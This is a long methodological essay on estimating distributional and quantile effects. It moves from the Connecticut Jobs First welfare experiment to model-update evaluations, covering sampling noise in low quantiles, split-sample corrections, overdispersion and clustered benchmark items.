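Economists evaluating the American welfare reforms of the 1990s had good randomized data and mostly used it to estimate means. Connecticut's Jobs First replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main US cash assistance programme for poor families. Under AFDC's long-run rules, recipients lost a dollar of benefit for each dollar they earned above a small allowance. Jobs First let them keep the whole benefit until their earnings reached the federal poverty line, where they lost all of it. It also limited them to 21 months of benefits.

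Standard labour supply theory predicts that these rules will raise some women's earnings and lower others'. Before the time limit, earnings should stay at zero for some women at the bottom and rise in the middle, where working becomes financially worthwhile. They should fall near the top, because some women can gain by working less and staying eligible.

The state hired the research organisation MDRC to test the programme. Between January 1996 and February 1997, 2,396 cases from the New Haven and Manchester welfare offices were randomly assigned to Jobs First and 2,407 to AFDC. Administrative records covered them for about four years. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, in *What Mean Impacts Miss* (2006), studied quarterly earnings, transfers (cash welfare plus food stamps) and total income, the sum of the two. At each of 97 percentiles, they subtracted the AFDC group's value from the Jobs First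 group's, the same difference a quantile regression on treatment alone would estimate. They also reweighted the data because the Jobs First women had, by chance, earned $107 a quarter less before the experiment. Each observation was one woman in one quarter, but they bootstrapped by woman to keep each woman's quarters together.

In the first seven quarters, before the time limit could bind, Jobs First raised mean earnings by an estimated $82 a quarter, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The quantile effects ranged from −$300 to +$500. They were zero up to the 48th percentile, where neither group had earnings, positive from the 49th to the 82nd, and negative from the 88th up. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for the losses at the top is marginal. A joint test gave a p-value of .07 or .11, depending on whether it included the 97th percentile.

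Total income after the time limit more closely resembles the case of a model update with a flat or rising average. In quarters 8 to 16, Jobs First raised mean income by only $14 a quarter, but the deciles changed much more.

| Percentile of quarterly income | AFDC | Jobs First | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20th | $200 | $150 | −$50 |
| 30th | $1,300 | $1,000 | −$300 |
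| 40th | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$100 |
| 50th | $2,350 | $2,400 | +$50 |
| 60th | $2,850 | $3,050 | +$200 |
| 70th | $3,500 | $3,800 | +$300 |
| 80th | $4,500 | $4,650 | +$150 |
| 90th | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |

A bootstrap test of the largest fall between the 19th and 38th percentiles gave a p-value of .022, and a broader test of the hypothesis that none of those percentiles fell gave .075. The evidence of a decline in the lower part of the distribution is therefore reasonably good but not overwhelming. Testing only the 10th percentile would have missed the decline, because neither group had any recorded income there. An evaluator who fixes τ at .10 in advance can miss a decline in the same way if a tenth of the items are broken.

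### Who lost in Connecticut

A quantile can't fall unless somebody loses, so Bitler and colleagues could conclude that the time-limited programme hurt some women, but they couldn't say which women or how many. They added that if women changed ranks in the way that produces the fewest losers, each loser's loss would be particularly large, as in the third row of the table of pairings.

Kline and Tartari (2015), in *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, give a specific reason to doubt that ranks held. Jobs First could draw one skilled woman into a job paying more than the poverty line while leading another to cut her earnings below it, which would reverse their order in the ranking. Kline and Tartari assumed, in place of a pairing, that a woman changes her choice only for an option the reform made more attractive, unless the reform made her original choice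 worse. From this, they showed that at least 20% of the women who would have been off welfare with relatively high earnings cut their earnings to qualify for welfare, and that at least 14% of those who would not have worked took jobs.

Sinning tried to recover the pairing between each woman's outcomes under the two programmes. The method predicts each woman's AFDC outcome from her background and earlier earnings, then randomly matches women across the two groups, keeping only matchings that reproduce the observed rank correlation between actual and predicted outcomes. It treats all such matchings as equally likely and averages over them. The estimated rank correlation between the paired outcomes was about 0.7 to 0.8 before the time limit and 0.6 to 0.7 afterwards, well below the 1.0 that rank preservation requires.

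The later results depended heavily on the choice of pairing. For income after the time limit, Bitler and colleagues' range of −$300 to +$300 became −$940 to +$880. For earnings, −$100 to +$800 became −$1,020 to +$900, and it widened to about −$3,100 to +$3,100 when Sinning sorted the effects within each matching before averaging. Sinning also found gains at the lower end of the income distribution and losses at the higher end, the reverse of the decile table.

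That reversal calls for caution because a woman with no income under AFDC can only be matched with someone who has the same income or more, so imperfect rank correlation by itself produces gains at the bottom and losses at the top. The assumption that all matchings are equally likely also can't be tested, as Sinning acknowledges. But the reanalysis shows that the two distributions reveal little about individual losses, even with thousands of people and a well-run lottery.

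### Whether subgroup means would have found the pattern

Most welfare researchers looked for uneven effects by comparing the means of subgroups. Bitler and colleagues (2006) split the women into high-school dropouts and graduates. The mean effects for the two groups differed only trivially, but the quantile effects within each group varied at least as much as in the whole sample.

Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, in *Can Variation in Subgroups' Average Treatment Effects Explain Treatment Effect Heterogeneity?* (2017), formally tested whether the quantile pattern could arise if the effect of Jobs First varied between subgroups but was the same for every woman within a subgroup. They calculated the mean effect for each subgroup, added it to the earnings of every AFDC woman in that subgroup, and compared the resulting earnings distribution with the actual distribution under Jobs First.

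The same procedure works on the earlier bilingual set of 20 Portuguese and 80 English items. The Portuguese mean rose by .06 and the English mean by .02, so the simulation adds .06 to every old Portuguese score and .02 to every old English score.

| Items | Old version | Simulated new version | Actual new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Portuguese | .20 | .26 | .10 |
| 16 Portuguese | .40 | .46 | .50 |
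| 16 English | .80 | .82 | .70 |
| 64 English | .90 | .92 | .95 |

No simulated quantile falls, but the actual lowest scores drop by .10, and so do the weaker English scores. The mean improves in both languages, so reporting only the two means would leave out the losses on a fifth of the items in each.

In the Jobs First data, the simulation failed because many women had no earnings. Adding a mean effect to zero gives all of them positive or negative earnings, whereas the real Jobs First group had zero earnings in 48% of quarters. Letting the mean effects differ from quarter to quarter barely helped. A third version left the zeros unchanged, reweighted the women so that the share without earnings matched the real one, and shifted only positive earnings. This came much closer, partly by construction, but it still understated the gains in the middle and didn't fully reproduce the losses at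 the top.

The estimated effects depended heavily on how the women were divided into subgroups. Mean effects were $105 for women without a high-school diploma and $42 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Splitting the women by their earnings seven quarters before the experiment gave mean effects of +$157 for those who had earned nothing, +$35 for low earners and −$361 for high earners. Simulations based on earnings history also showed more of the losses at the top than simulations based on education, marital status or children's ages.

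Bitler and colleagues tested the third version separately in each subgroup and quarter, correcting for the number of tests. For education, one of 21 tests rejected constant effects at the 5% level, which is enough to reject the claim that they hold in all 21. The same was true of earnings seven quarters earlier. When they crossed two characteristics to form finer subgroups, they rejected constant effects for 6 of 15 combinations at the 5% level and 10 at the 10% level. The five they did not reject at 10% all used earnings history. They call the overall rejection resounding. That seems fair for demographic subgroups, but the results for the finest subgroups are harder to interpret, because smaller groups and a stricter correction both make rejection less likely whether or not effects are constant.

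### From welfare recipients to evaluation items

The warning about subgroup means applies directly to evaluation sets. Evaluators who have both versions' scores on every item can examine the spread of paired changes within each language or topic, which is easier than simulating a distribution under constant effects. The success of earnings history also suggests grouping items by the old version's scores, as well as by subject. Evaluators should form those groups from one set of answers and measure the change with another, since an item on which the old version scored badly by chance will tend to improve on a second attempt.

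The statistical basis of the Jobs First results doesn't transfer so easily to benchmarks. The women were separate people from the caseloads of two identifiable welfare offices, and a lottery decided which programme each of them entered. Du and Li's methods rely only on such a lottery. They treat each person's outcomes as fixed and attribute all the uncertainty to the assignment. When both versions of a model answer every item, there is no random assignment, so the uncertainty comes from the randomness of the models' answers and the choice of items. A standard error for the choice of items makes sense only if the items represent some larger population and their results are independent of one another.

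Bitler and colleagues also used their quantile estimates to test a prediction from labour supply theory, that there would be gains in the middle of the earnings distribution and losses near the top. Evaluators rarely have a comparable theory of where a model update will do harm. If they search every percentile for a fall, they need the simultaneous bands described earlier, which make a fall of any given size harder to establish.

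## How sampling noise distorts the lower tail: theory and simulation

Most of the examples so far treat pass probabilities as known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate each one from K answers marked right or wrong. The estimation errors average out in a mean, but they push low quantiles down, make the worst items look worse than they are, and can hide a real fall.

### One answer per item

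With one answer per item, every score is 0 or 1, and so is every quantile. Suppose accuracy rises from 66% to 70%. The old version scores zero on 34% of the items, so its quantile is 0 at every τ up to .34 and 1 above that. The new version's quantile switches from 0 to 1 at .30. The score-quantile change is therefore zero up to τ = .30, +1 between .30 and .34, and zero again above .34. A test at the 10th percentile would find no change however much performance on the weakest items had dropped, because the two accuracies determine the whole curve.

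Adding items doesn't solve this. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that K answers per item provide information only about the first K moments of the pass probabilities, which are the averages of p, p², …, pᴷ. One answer per item therefore gives information only about the mean, so a set in which every item has a pass probability of .70 gives the same 70% accuracy as a set in which 70% of items always pass and the rest always fail. A second answer separates them, because the model gets both answers right on 49% of items in the first set and 70% in the second.

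### How repeated sampling creates a false tail

Suppose every item has a pass probability of .70, so the true 10th percentile is also .70. With ten answers per item, about 5% of the items in a large set will have four or fewer correct answers by chance, and about 15% will have five or fewer, so the 10th percentile of the observed scores is .50. With 50 answers per item, it is .62.

If an evaluator has 50 answers per item from the old version and 10 from the new one, the 10th percentile will appear to fall by 12 points even though no item has changed. The mean is .70 for both versions, so comparing averages would not reveal the error. Having more answers from the new version would produce a false improvement instead.

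The simplest remedy is to use the same K for both versions, discarding extra answers at random if necessary. When the answers to each item are independent, this prevents this kind of false alarm. A higher pass probability makes high counts more likely, so if no true quantile fell, no observed quantile will fall except by chance. A well-established fall at equal K therefore means that some true quantile fell, though possibly at a different τ or by a different amount.

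A comparison with equal K can still miss a decline in the lower tail. If every item starts at .70 and the new version raises 80% of them to .80 but lowers the other 20% to .50, the mean rises to .74 while the true 10th percentile falls by 20 points.

| Basis for the 10th percentile | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers per item | .50 | .50 | 0 |
| 50 answers per item | .62 | .50 | −.12 |
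| True pass probabilities | .70 | .50 | −.20 |

With ten answers per item, items on which the old version scored low by chance look just like items on which the new version actually got worse. Even with 50 answers per item, the comparison recovers only 12 of the 20 points lost.

### Why noise cancels in a mean but not in a quantile

Sampling noise can make an item's score too high or too low, but these errors average zero over many repetitions, so the mean across items is unbiased. A quantile depends on how many scores lie on each side of a cut-off, so an error matters only if it moves a score across. Near a low cut-off, there are usually more items just above than just below, so noise moves more scores down across it than up. This leaves too many scores below the cut-off, which lowers the estimated quantile.

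Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*, studied how errors in the outcome variable affect quantile regression coefficients. Economists generally ignore these errors because they leave the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression unbiased. In quantile regression, however, an error can move an observation to the other side of the fitted line, where the check loss gives it a different weight. At τ = .10, moving an observation from above the line to below it changes its weight from .10 to .90.

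Hausman and colleagues simulated 100,000 observations, far more than most evaluation sets contain, and repeated the simulation 500 times. The true effect of one covariate rose from 1.105 at the 10th percentile to 2.460 at the 90th. Without noise, quantile regression recovered both figures. With normally distributed noise of variance 4 in the outcome, the average estimates were 1.26 and 2.25, and with variance 16 they were 1.37 and 2.11. They call this compression bias because the estimates at both ends move toward the middle.

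The missed fall in the table is an example of this. The true version coefficient is −.20 in the lowest fifth of the distribution and +.10 everywhere else. Each observed quantile mixes items from different true ranks, so the estimated coefficients blend the fall with the gain. Noise therefore makes the coefficients more similar across quantiles, even though it widens the spread of scores.

Hausman and colleagues' correction estimates the distribution of the noise along with the coefficients. Applied to US wage data from 2000, it estimated that the return to education at the top of the wage distribution was more than three times the return anywhere else, while standard methods found a twofold difference. But the correction requires at least one covariate that varies continuously, so a model-version column, which takes only two values, isn't enough on its own. It also assumes that the noise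 doesn't depend on the true value. Benchmark scores violate this assumption. With ten answers per item, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of .145 when the pass probability is .70, .069 when it is .95, and zero when the model always passes or always fails.

A formula by Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, does allow the noise to vary with the true value. For pass probabilities, the bias in an observed quantile becomes approximately

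−[v′(q) + v(q) f′(q)/f(q)]/(2K), with v(p) = p(1 − p),

where q is the true quantile, f is the density of pass probabilities and a prime denotes a slope. In the lower tail the density usually rises with p, so the bias is usually negative. If the low end resembles a normal distribution with mean .70 and standard deviation .20, the true 10th percentile is .44, and the formula gives a bias of about −.085 at K = 10 and −.017 at K = 50.

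The number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger set narrows the confidence interval around the same wrong value, which can make the inference worse. Jochmans and Weidner show that ordinary intervals are reliable only if the number of items divided by K² is small. For 500 items, that ratio is 5 at K = 10 and 0.2 at K = 50. Their derivation assumes smooth distributions and noise that never vanishes. Counts of correct answers don't exactly meet either assumption, so the formula is better for estimating the size of the problem than for correcting it precisely.

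### Choosing the worst items makes them look worse

Sampling noise distorts the lower tail of paired changes as well as that of scores. Suppose every item has a pass probability of .70 under both versions, and each version answers each item 20 times. The observed changes have a standard deviation of 14.5 points, and the worst tenth of them will average a loss of about 25 points, although no item changed. These items are at the bottom because their observed pass rates were high by chance under the old version and low by chance under the new one.

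Grouping items by the old version's observed score causes a related error. With ten answers per item and all pass probabilities still at .70, items with five or fewer correct answers average .46. On the next run they average .70, an apparent gain of 24 points. Items with nine or ten correct answers average .92 and appear to lose 22 points. This is regression to the mean. In a study of an update, it can hide real harm to the items with the lowest old scores and make those with the highest appear harmed when they were not.

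Sampling noise also affects the sets of supposedly solved tasks that developers keep for catching regressions. An item with a pass probability of .90 has a 35% chance of passing ten trials out of ten. If a developer admits only items with a perfect record, some .90 items will be included, and they will average .90 on the next run even if the model has not changed.

Splitting the answers corrects both errors. One half is used to select the group's items, and the other to measure their change. If the answers are independent, luck in the selection doesn't carry over to the measurement. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) compared questions asked with and without irrelevant text in front of them, using 20 answers for each version. They averaged the results over 200 random splits, using each half in both roles. The table gives some of their worst-decile losses, in percentage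 points, with and without splitting. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are sets of difficult academic questions.

| Model and benchmark | Same answers select and measure | Split answers | Correlation of item changes between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 | 5.3 | .35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPQA | 26.1 | 10.2 | .32 |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 12.0 | .62 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 56.5 | 51.8 | .87 |

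The last column gives the correlation between each question's change in one half of the answers and its change in the other. Where that correlation was low, most of the apparent loss disappeared after splitting. Mistral-Large-3's losses were large and repeatable, and splitting hardly altered them. (Zhang and colleagues' main results instead subtract a noise floor estimated by the bootstrap.)

### What split samples estimate

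The split-sample figure is an unbiased estimate of the true average loss among the items chosen by the selecting half, which aren't necessarily the items that truly lost most. Suppose ten items in every hundred fall from .70 to .40 and the other ninety stay at .70, so the true worst-decile loss is 30 points. With 20 answers per item from each version and no splitting, the estimate is about 36 points. With splitting, only ten answers per item from each version are used to choose the items. Fewer than half of the chosen items actually got worse, and the estimate is about 14 points.

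In this example the true loss lies between the two estimates, and the same holds generally for their expected values. No group of items can have a larger true average loss than the true worst group of the same size, so the split-sample estimate is on average no larger than the true worst-group loss. The unsplit estimate is based on whichever items look worst, so on average it is at least as large as that loss. Reporting both gives a rough range, which the evaluator still has to widen to allow for chance error in each estimate. The range for GPT-5.5's worst-decile loss on Humanity's Last Exam was about 5 to 17 points, too wide to show much about how large the loss was. For Mistral-Large-3 on MMLU-Pro, the range was only 52 to 57 points.

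More answers per item narrow the range from both sides. Using more of the answers to select items and fewer to measure them would also improve the selection, but it would make the measurement noisier.

### Items that got worse and items that were always bad

Even a perfect estimate of the worst changes leaves out items that the model consistently fails. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with known pass probabilities. In the "stable-poor" scenario, the model performs badly on a group of items under both conditions and nothing changes between conditions, so the true worst-decile change is zero. Yet the worst tenth of items has a true expected loss of .80. If the loss is simply the chance of a wrong answer, those items have an average pass probability of .20.

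Reynolds split the simulated answers in halves, as above. The estimated tail change was .0013 and the estimated worst-decile loss was .7911, each close to its target. The update was harmless, but the model was dangerous on a tenth of its items, and an evaluator who reported only one of the estimates would miss one of these facts. In a quantile regression on version, α(τ) would reflect the old version's poor scores and β(τ) would be zero.

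Reynolds built the scenario to contain this gap, so it isn't evidence of how often real updates look like it. It is useful for checking that the estimators can distinguish the two situations. The change matters most to someone deciding whether to replace the old version, but for someone deciding whether to deploy the model at all, an old failure does as much harm as a new one.

The paper also distinguishes the items with the highest expected loss from the single answers with the highest actual loss. If every item has a pass probability of .70, the worst tenth of items has an expected loss of .30, but the worst tenth of single answers has a loss of 1, because 30% of answers are wrong. A wrong answer can come from a risky item or from bad luck, so single answers can't identify which items need attention.

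### Recovering the distribution of pass probabilities

An evaluator can also try to remove the noise from the whole distribution instead of correcting the worst items. Jochmans and Weidner offer a simple method, the split-panel jackknife. If the bias is proportional to 1/K, halving the number of answers per item doubles it, so the evaluator can estimate the bias by comparing the two results. The corrected quantile is twice the estimate from all the answers minus the average of the estimates from the two halves. When every pass probability is .70, ten answers give a 10th percentile of .50 and each half of five gives .40, so the correction yields .60 and removes half of the error. Some error remains because identical items have no smooth density, which makes the bias shrink more slowly than 1/K.

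In deconvolution, the evaluator counts how many items had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to K correct answers, then finds the distribution of pass probabilities that would make those counts most likely. In the uniform example, the counts would match those expected from ten independent answers per item, each with a .70 chance of being correct, so the method would return a distribution concentrated near .70 and largely remove the false tail. Frederic Lord studied this problem for psychological tests in the 1960s.

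In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) worked out how accurately the distribution of pass probabilities can be estimated from K attempts per item. They measured error by sorting the true and estimated probabilities and averaging the gaps between them. For raw scores, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, however many items there are. With enough items, maximum likelihood improves this to 1/K when K is small, and to 1/√(K log N) for larger K, where N is the number of items.

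Having few answers limits how accurate any method can be. Tian and colleagues proved that for every method there is some distribution on which the expected error exceeds 1/(4K), which is 2.5 points at K = 10. This error is averaged over all ranks, so the error at the 10th percentile may be larger. Different distributions can also share their first K moments, in which case they fit the same counts equally well.

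Tian and colleagues extended their method to pairs of probabilities. An evaluator could use it to estimate the joint distribution of old and new pass probabilities, and from that the distribution of paired changes. It wouldn't identify which items got worse, so a customer couldn't use it to decide which prompts to rewrite. It also needs many items. Part of their error bound for single probabilities grows roughly like 3ᴷ/√N, which at K = 10 makes the guarantee useless for a few hundred items, although the method did well on the data they tried. Jochmans and Weidner warn that deconvolution can behave poorly in small samples and that it is unclear how to build confidence intervals from it.

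Shrinkage improves the estimates of individual items but understates the spread across them. It pulls each item's score towards the overall mean, by more when the score is noisier. Suppose pass probabilities have a mean of .70 and a standard deviation of .20, and each item has ten answers. The raw scores then have a standard deviation of .24, so the lower tail looks worse than it is. Standard shrinkage reduces the standard deviation to .17, which is below the true value and makes the tail look too good.

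### More variation than binomial sampling predicts

All these corrections assume that the K answers to an item are independent and equally likely to be correct, so that the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek (2026) reported in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents. They fitted a hierarchical Rasch model, which predicts success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, to results from AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and Toolathlon (a set of tool-use tasks). Replacing the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, which adds one parameter for the extra variation, markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

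*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, is a second case. Its beta-binomial model beat the binomial version by 155 points (standard error 21) in expected log predictive density, which measures how well a statistical model predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

Correlation between answers to the same item adds variation to the observed scores, which makes the false tail longer. Suppose every item has an overall pass probability of .70, but answers to the same item have a correlation of .10, perhaps because several runs shared a faulty tool server. Ten answers then contain about as much information as five independent ones, and the 10th percentile of the observed scores is .40 instead of .50. If only the new version's runs have this problem, the 10th percentile will fall by 10 points even with equal K and no change in any pass probability.

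Split samples fail in the same way if runs from one faulty session land in both halves. The evaluator can avoid this by spreading the runs over several sessions and putting all of a session's runs in the same half. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, note that provider caching or changes in how the provider serves the model would also make runs dependent. They couldn't check for gradual drift because their requests went through batch systems that don't reveal the processing order.

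A beta-binomial model can fit better even if the runs themselves were stable. These models commonly allow one random deviation for each pair of agent and task, and that deviation also absorbs lasting differences, such as an agent being worse at one task than its general ability and the task's difficulty predict. In a study of updates, a lasting weakness that appears with the new version is a real item loss, but such a model would count it as extra variation. Repeating the same tasks on different days can separate a lasting weakness from a temporary problem such as a server fault, because the weakness will recur and the fault usually won't.

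Evaluators can also use a beta distribution to describe how pass probabilities vary between items, then calculate any quantile from it. This is more stable than deconvolution in small sets because it estimates only two numbers, but the shape of the tail depends partly on the assumed distribution. In the example where 20% of items fell to .50 and the rest rose to .80, a beta distribution with the same mean and spread has its 10th percentile at about .58, above the true value of .50. The smooth curve understates the decline because it spreads it over the whole low end. A cluster of broken items in an evaluation set would cause the same problem.

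### What repeated answers cost

Every remedy works better with more answers. But collecting 20 answers per item from each of two versions on 500 items means 20,000 answers, which may be impractical for agents that take hours on each task.

Zhou and colleagues' measurements show why evaluators who care only about averages have little reason to repeat runs. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of problems passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval around a typical model's mean score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. They calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile for making a mean more precise once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 answers.

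That calculation doesn't apply to the lower tail, because a single answer per item gives no information about it. But the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that repeats will often be informative on only a minority of items. An evaluator can run every item a few times under both versions, then spend the rest of the budget on the items with mixed or differing results, using only the new answers to measure the change. This approach may miss small losses on items that happened to pass every early trial. It would also need to be reconsidered at higher temperatures, because Zhou and colleagues mostly used .3, and more randomness would produce more mixed results.

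If at least a tenth of the problems always fail under both versions, the 10th percentile stays at zero, as it does with broken items, and more repeats will not make it informative. Repeats also do not reduce the uncertainty from using these 99 problems instead of another 99.

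## When evaluation items are not independent draws from a defined population

Most of the standard errors so far assume that the items are independent and come from a population whose 10th percentile is of interest. Evaluation sets often violate both assumptions. If ten questions share a passage, the estimated percentile is still about right in a large set, but its standard error is too small. If nobody can say what population the items were sampled from, the standard error may be correct, but the percentile describes only the items in the set.

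Whether this matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | Does it need independent items? | Does it need a population? |
|---|---|---|
| The 10th percentile of these 500 items fell | No | No |
| It would also fall on other items from the same source | Yes, or independent clusters | Yes, a source that supplied these items at random |
| It will fall among next month's requests | Yes, or independent clusters | Yes, a source that resembles the requests, or weights that make up the difference |

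Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that unless the prompts are a sample from a larger population, the gap between two models on those prompts is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. That is strictly true only when the evaluator knows the pass probabilities. With ten answers per item, the answers are still random, and sampling noise still biases low quantiles.

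Evaluators who report error bars usually follow Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and assume that the questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption lets them calculate a standard error, but it leaves unclear which real questions the result applies to.

### The design effect

Items can be related in several ways. Reading tests include several questions about one passage. Developers generate many items from one template or translate one question into ten languages. Some sets contain near-duplicates that nobody has marked as such.

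The design effect is the factor by which such relations increase the variance of an estimate. For clusters of m items each, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. It comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m when sizes differ.

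For a mean, r is the correlation between the scores of items in the same cluster, while for a quantile it is the correlation between whether each one falls below the cut-off. If r is .3 at the 10th percentile, an item has a 37% chance of falling below the cut-off when another item in its cluster does, compared with 10% overall.

In the earlier example of 500 items, the change in the 10th percentile had a standard error of 2.53 points. Suppose those items come in 50 clusters of ten. For a change between versions, r describes how much items in the same cluster tend to cross the cut-off together. If r is .3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × .3 = 3.7, so the 500 items carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 3.7, from 2.53 points to 4.9. A measured fall of 7 points would be significant if the items were independent, but it isn't with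 this clustering. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 5 points, the evaluator would need about 3,700 items instead of 1,000.

An r measured on average scores can be a poor guide to r in the lower tail. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .5 within clusters, indicators of whether each score falls below the 10th percentile correlate at only .25. But a passage with a wrong answer key puts all its questions in the lower tail together, which raises r there while barely affecting the median.

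An r measured on one version's scores is a poor estimate of the r for the change between two versions. A hard passage lowers both versions' scores, so its effect largely cancels in the difference, and the remaining correlation comes from passages that the update affected differently. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt correlated at .26, so for estimating an overall rate the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. For comparing the models, the same correlation improved precision because every model answered every prompt. Applying the design effect of 5.9 to that comparison would have lowered the estimated precision when it should have been raised. Miller's formula for comparing two models avoids this mistake by clustering the item-by-item differences.

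### How related benchmark items are

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the design effect.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
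| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

With clusters of ten, MGSM's ratio implies an r of about .28, close to the value in the example above. RACE-H shows that shared passages don't always matter much. All three figures are for one model's average score, so the effect on a change in the 10th percentile could be smaller or larger.

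Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for related prompts without using labelled clusters. They tested 8 to 14 models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, on each of four benchmarks. They measured how similar the models' results were on every pair of prompts, compared this with the similarity after shuffling the results at random, and found more similarity than chance on all four benchmarks. But the shuffling also removes differences in difficulty. If some questions are hard for every model, their results will look related even when the benchmark's makers drew each question independently. The test therefore can't show that the items violate the independence assumed when calculating a standard error.

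Ailem and colleagues also gave the prompts random weights 100,000 times. Scores moved by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and on ANLI, a set of inference problems written to fool models, the top two models changed places under about half of the weightings. Statisticians use the same kind of random weights to simulate ordinary sampling error, a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. With 1,200 independent items and an accuracy of 50%, the weighted score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the extremes of 100,000 draws would lie about 6 points either side of the average. Independent items would therefore produce much of the reported movement. Weights based on clusters of prompts with similar results moved some models up to five places in the ranking.

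They found that prompts with similar wording had similar results only on the news summarization benchmark. On ANLI, similar wording didn't predict similar results, but similarity in the human annotators' explanations of why a model had failed did. An evaluator who looks for clusters by comparing texts may therefore miss items that fail for the same reason.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, and calculates that they carry about as much information as 130 independent observations. If every rule had produced the same number of questions, r would be about .9. The three best models were within one point of each other, and rule-level tests couldn't separate them. A tenth of the questions, 669, is equivalent to only about 13 independent observations,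 which is very little evidence about a 10th percentile.

Near-duplicates are harder to allow for because no passage number or template name marks them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined the tools that models have to call in version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Even after deduplication, 16.7% of the tools had a near-duplicate, nearly always in a different task. In a random draw of real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, 2.8% had a near-duplicate, always on the same server. This kind of repetition across supposedly separate tasks did not appear among the independent authors' tools. It may not mean that models pass and fail these tasks together, since wording predicted results poorly in the study by Ailem and colleagues.

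Kotawala examined MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating the questions as independent, Kotawala found that the benchmark was too small to detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten with 80% power. When Kotawala treated the subjects as clusters, the benchmark was too small to detect six of the nine.

The right figure depends on the population. *GYROval* (2026) cites an argument by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment, not on correlation alone. If the claim concerns more questions from the same 14 subjects, the subjects are fixed and clustering by subject is inappropriate. If it concerns subjects that the benchmark left out, the evaluator has a sample of only 14 subjects, which were chosen deliberately.

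### Quantile regression with clusters

Clustering changes the standard error of a quantile regression but not the estimate. *Quantile Regression with Clustered Data* (Parente and Santos Silva, 2016) proves that the ordinary estimate still approaches the true value as the number of clusters grows, provided the clusters are independent draws from the same population. It also derives a standard error that allows for correlation within clusters and a test for that correlation. In its simplest form, the test checks whether items in the same cluster fall on the same side of the fitted quantile more often than independent items would.

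The evaluator can also account for clusters in a bootstrap by drawing whole clusters instead of individual items, so the ten questions on a passage, with both versions' scores on each, enter a simulated sample together or not at all. Hagemann (2014), in *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models*, developed a variant that keeps every cluster but perturbs its influence on the fit with a random weight. Hagemann proved that this variant works for a range of quantiles at once, so it can also provide simultaneous bands.

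Both approaches need many clusters. Hagemann simulated clusters of 5 to 15 observations with a correlation of .5. The table shows how often the bootstrap test rejected a true hypothesis about the median, which should happen 5% of the time, and a false one about the 75th percentile.

| Number of clusters | False alarms | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 32.8% |
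| 100 | 5.4% | 87.6% |

With 20 clusters the error rate is tolerable, but the test misses two-thirds of the real effects. Methods that ignored the clusters produced far too many false positives. Conventional clustered standard errors are also too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that about 50 are needed. The 10th percentile is likely to be harder to test than the quantiles in these simulations. If the 50 lowest items in a set of 500 come from six passages, the result depends mostly on those six, however many passages the rest of the set contains.

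*Inference on quantile processes with a finite number of clusters* (Hagemann, 2023) proposes a different test for data with a few large clusters. The evaluator estimates the change separately in each cluster. If the update made no difference, each estimate is about as likely to be negative as positive. The evaluator reverses the signs of the estimates in every possible combination, averages the estimates each time, and checks whether the observed average is extreme among the results. Hagemann found that the test performs well with as few as five clusters when each provides its own estimate of the effect, as it does when both versions answer every item. When the comparison is between clusters, the test needs about twelve.

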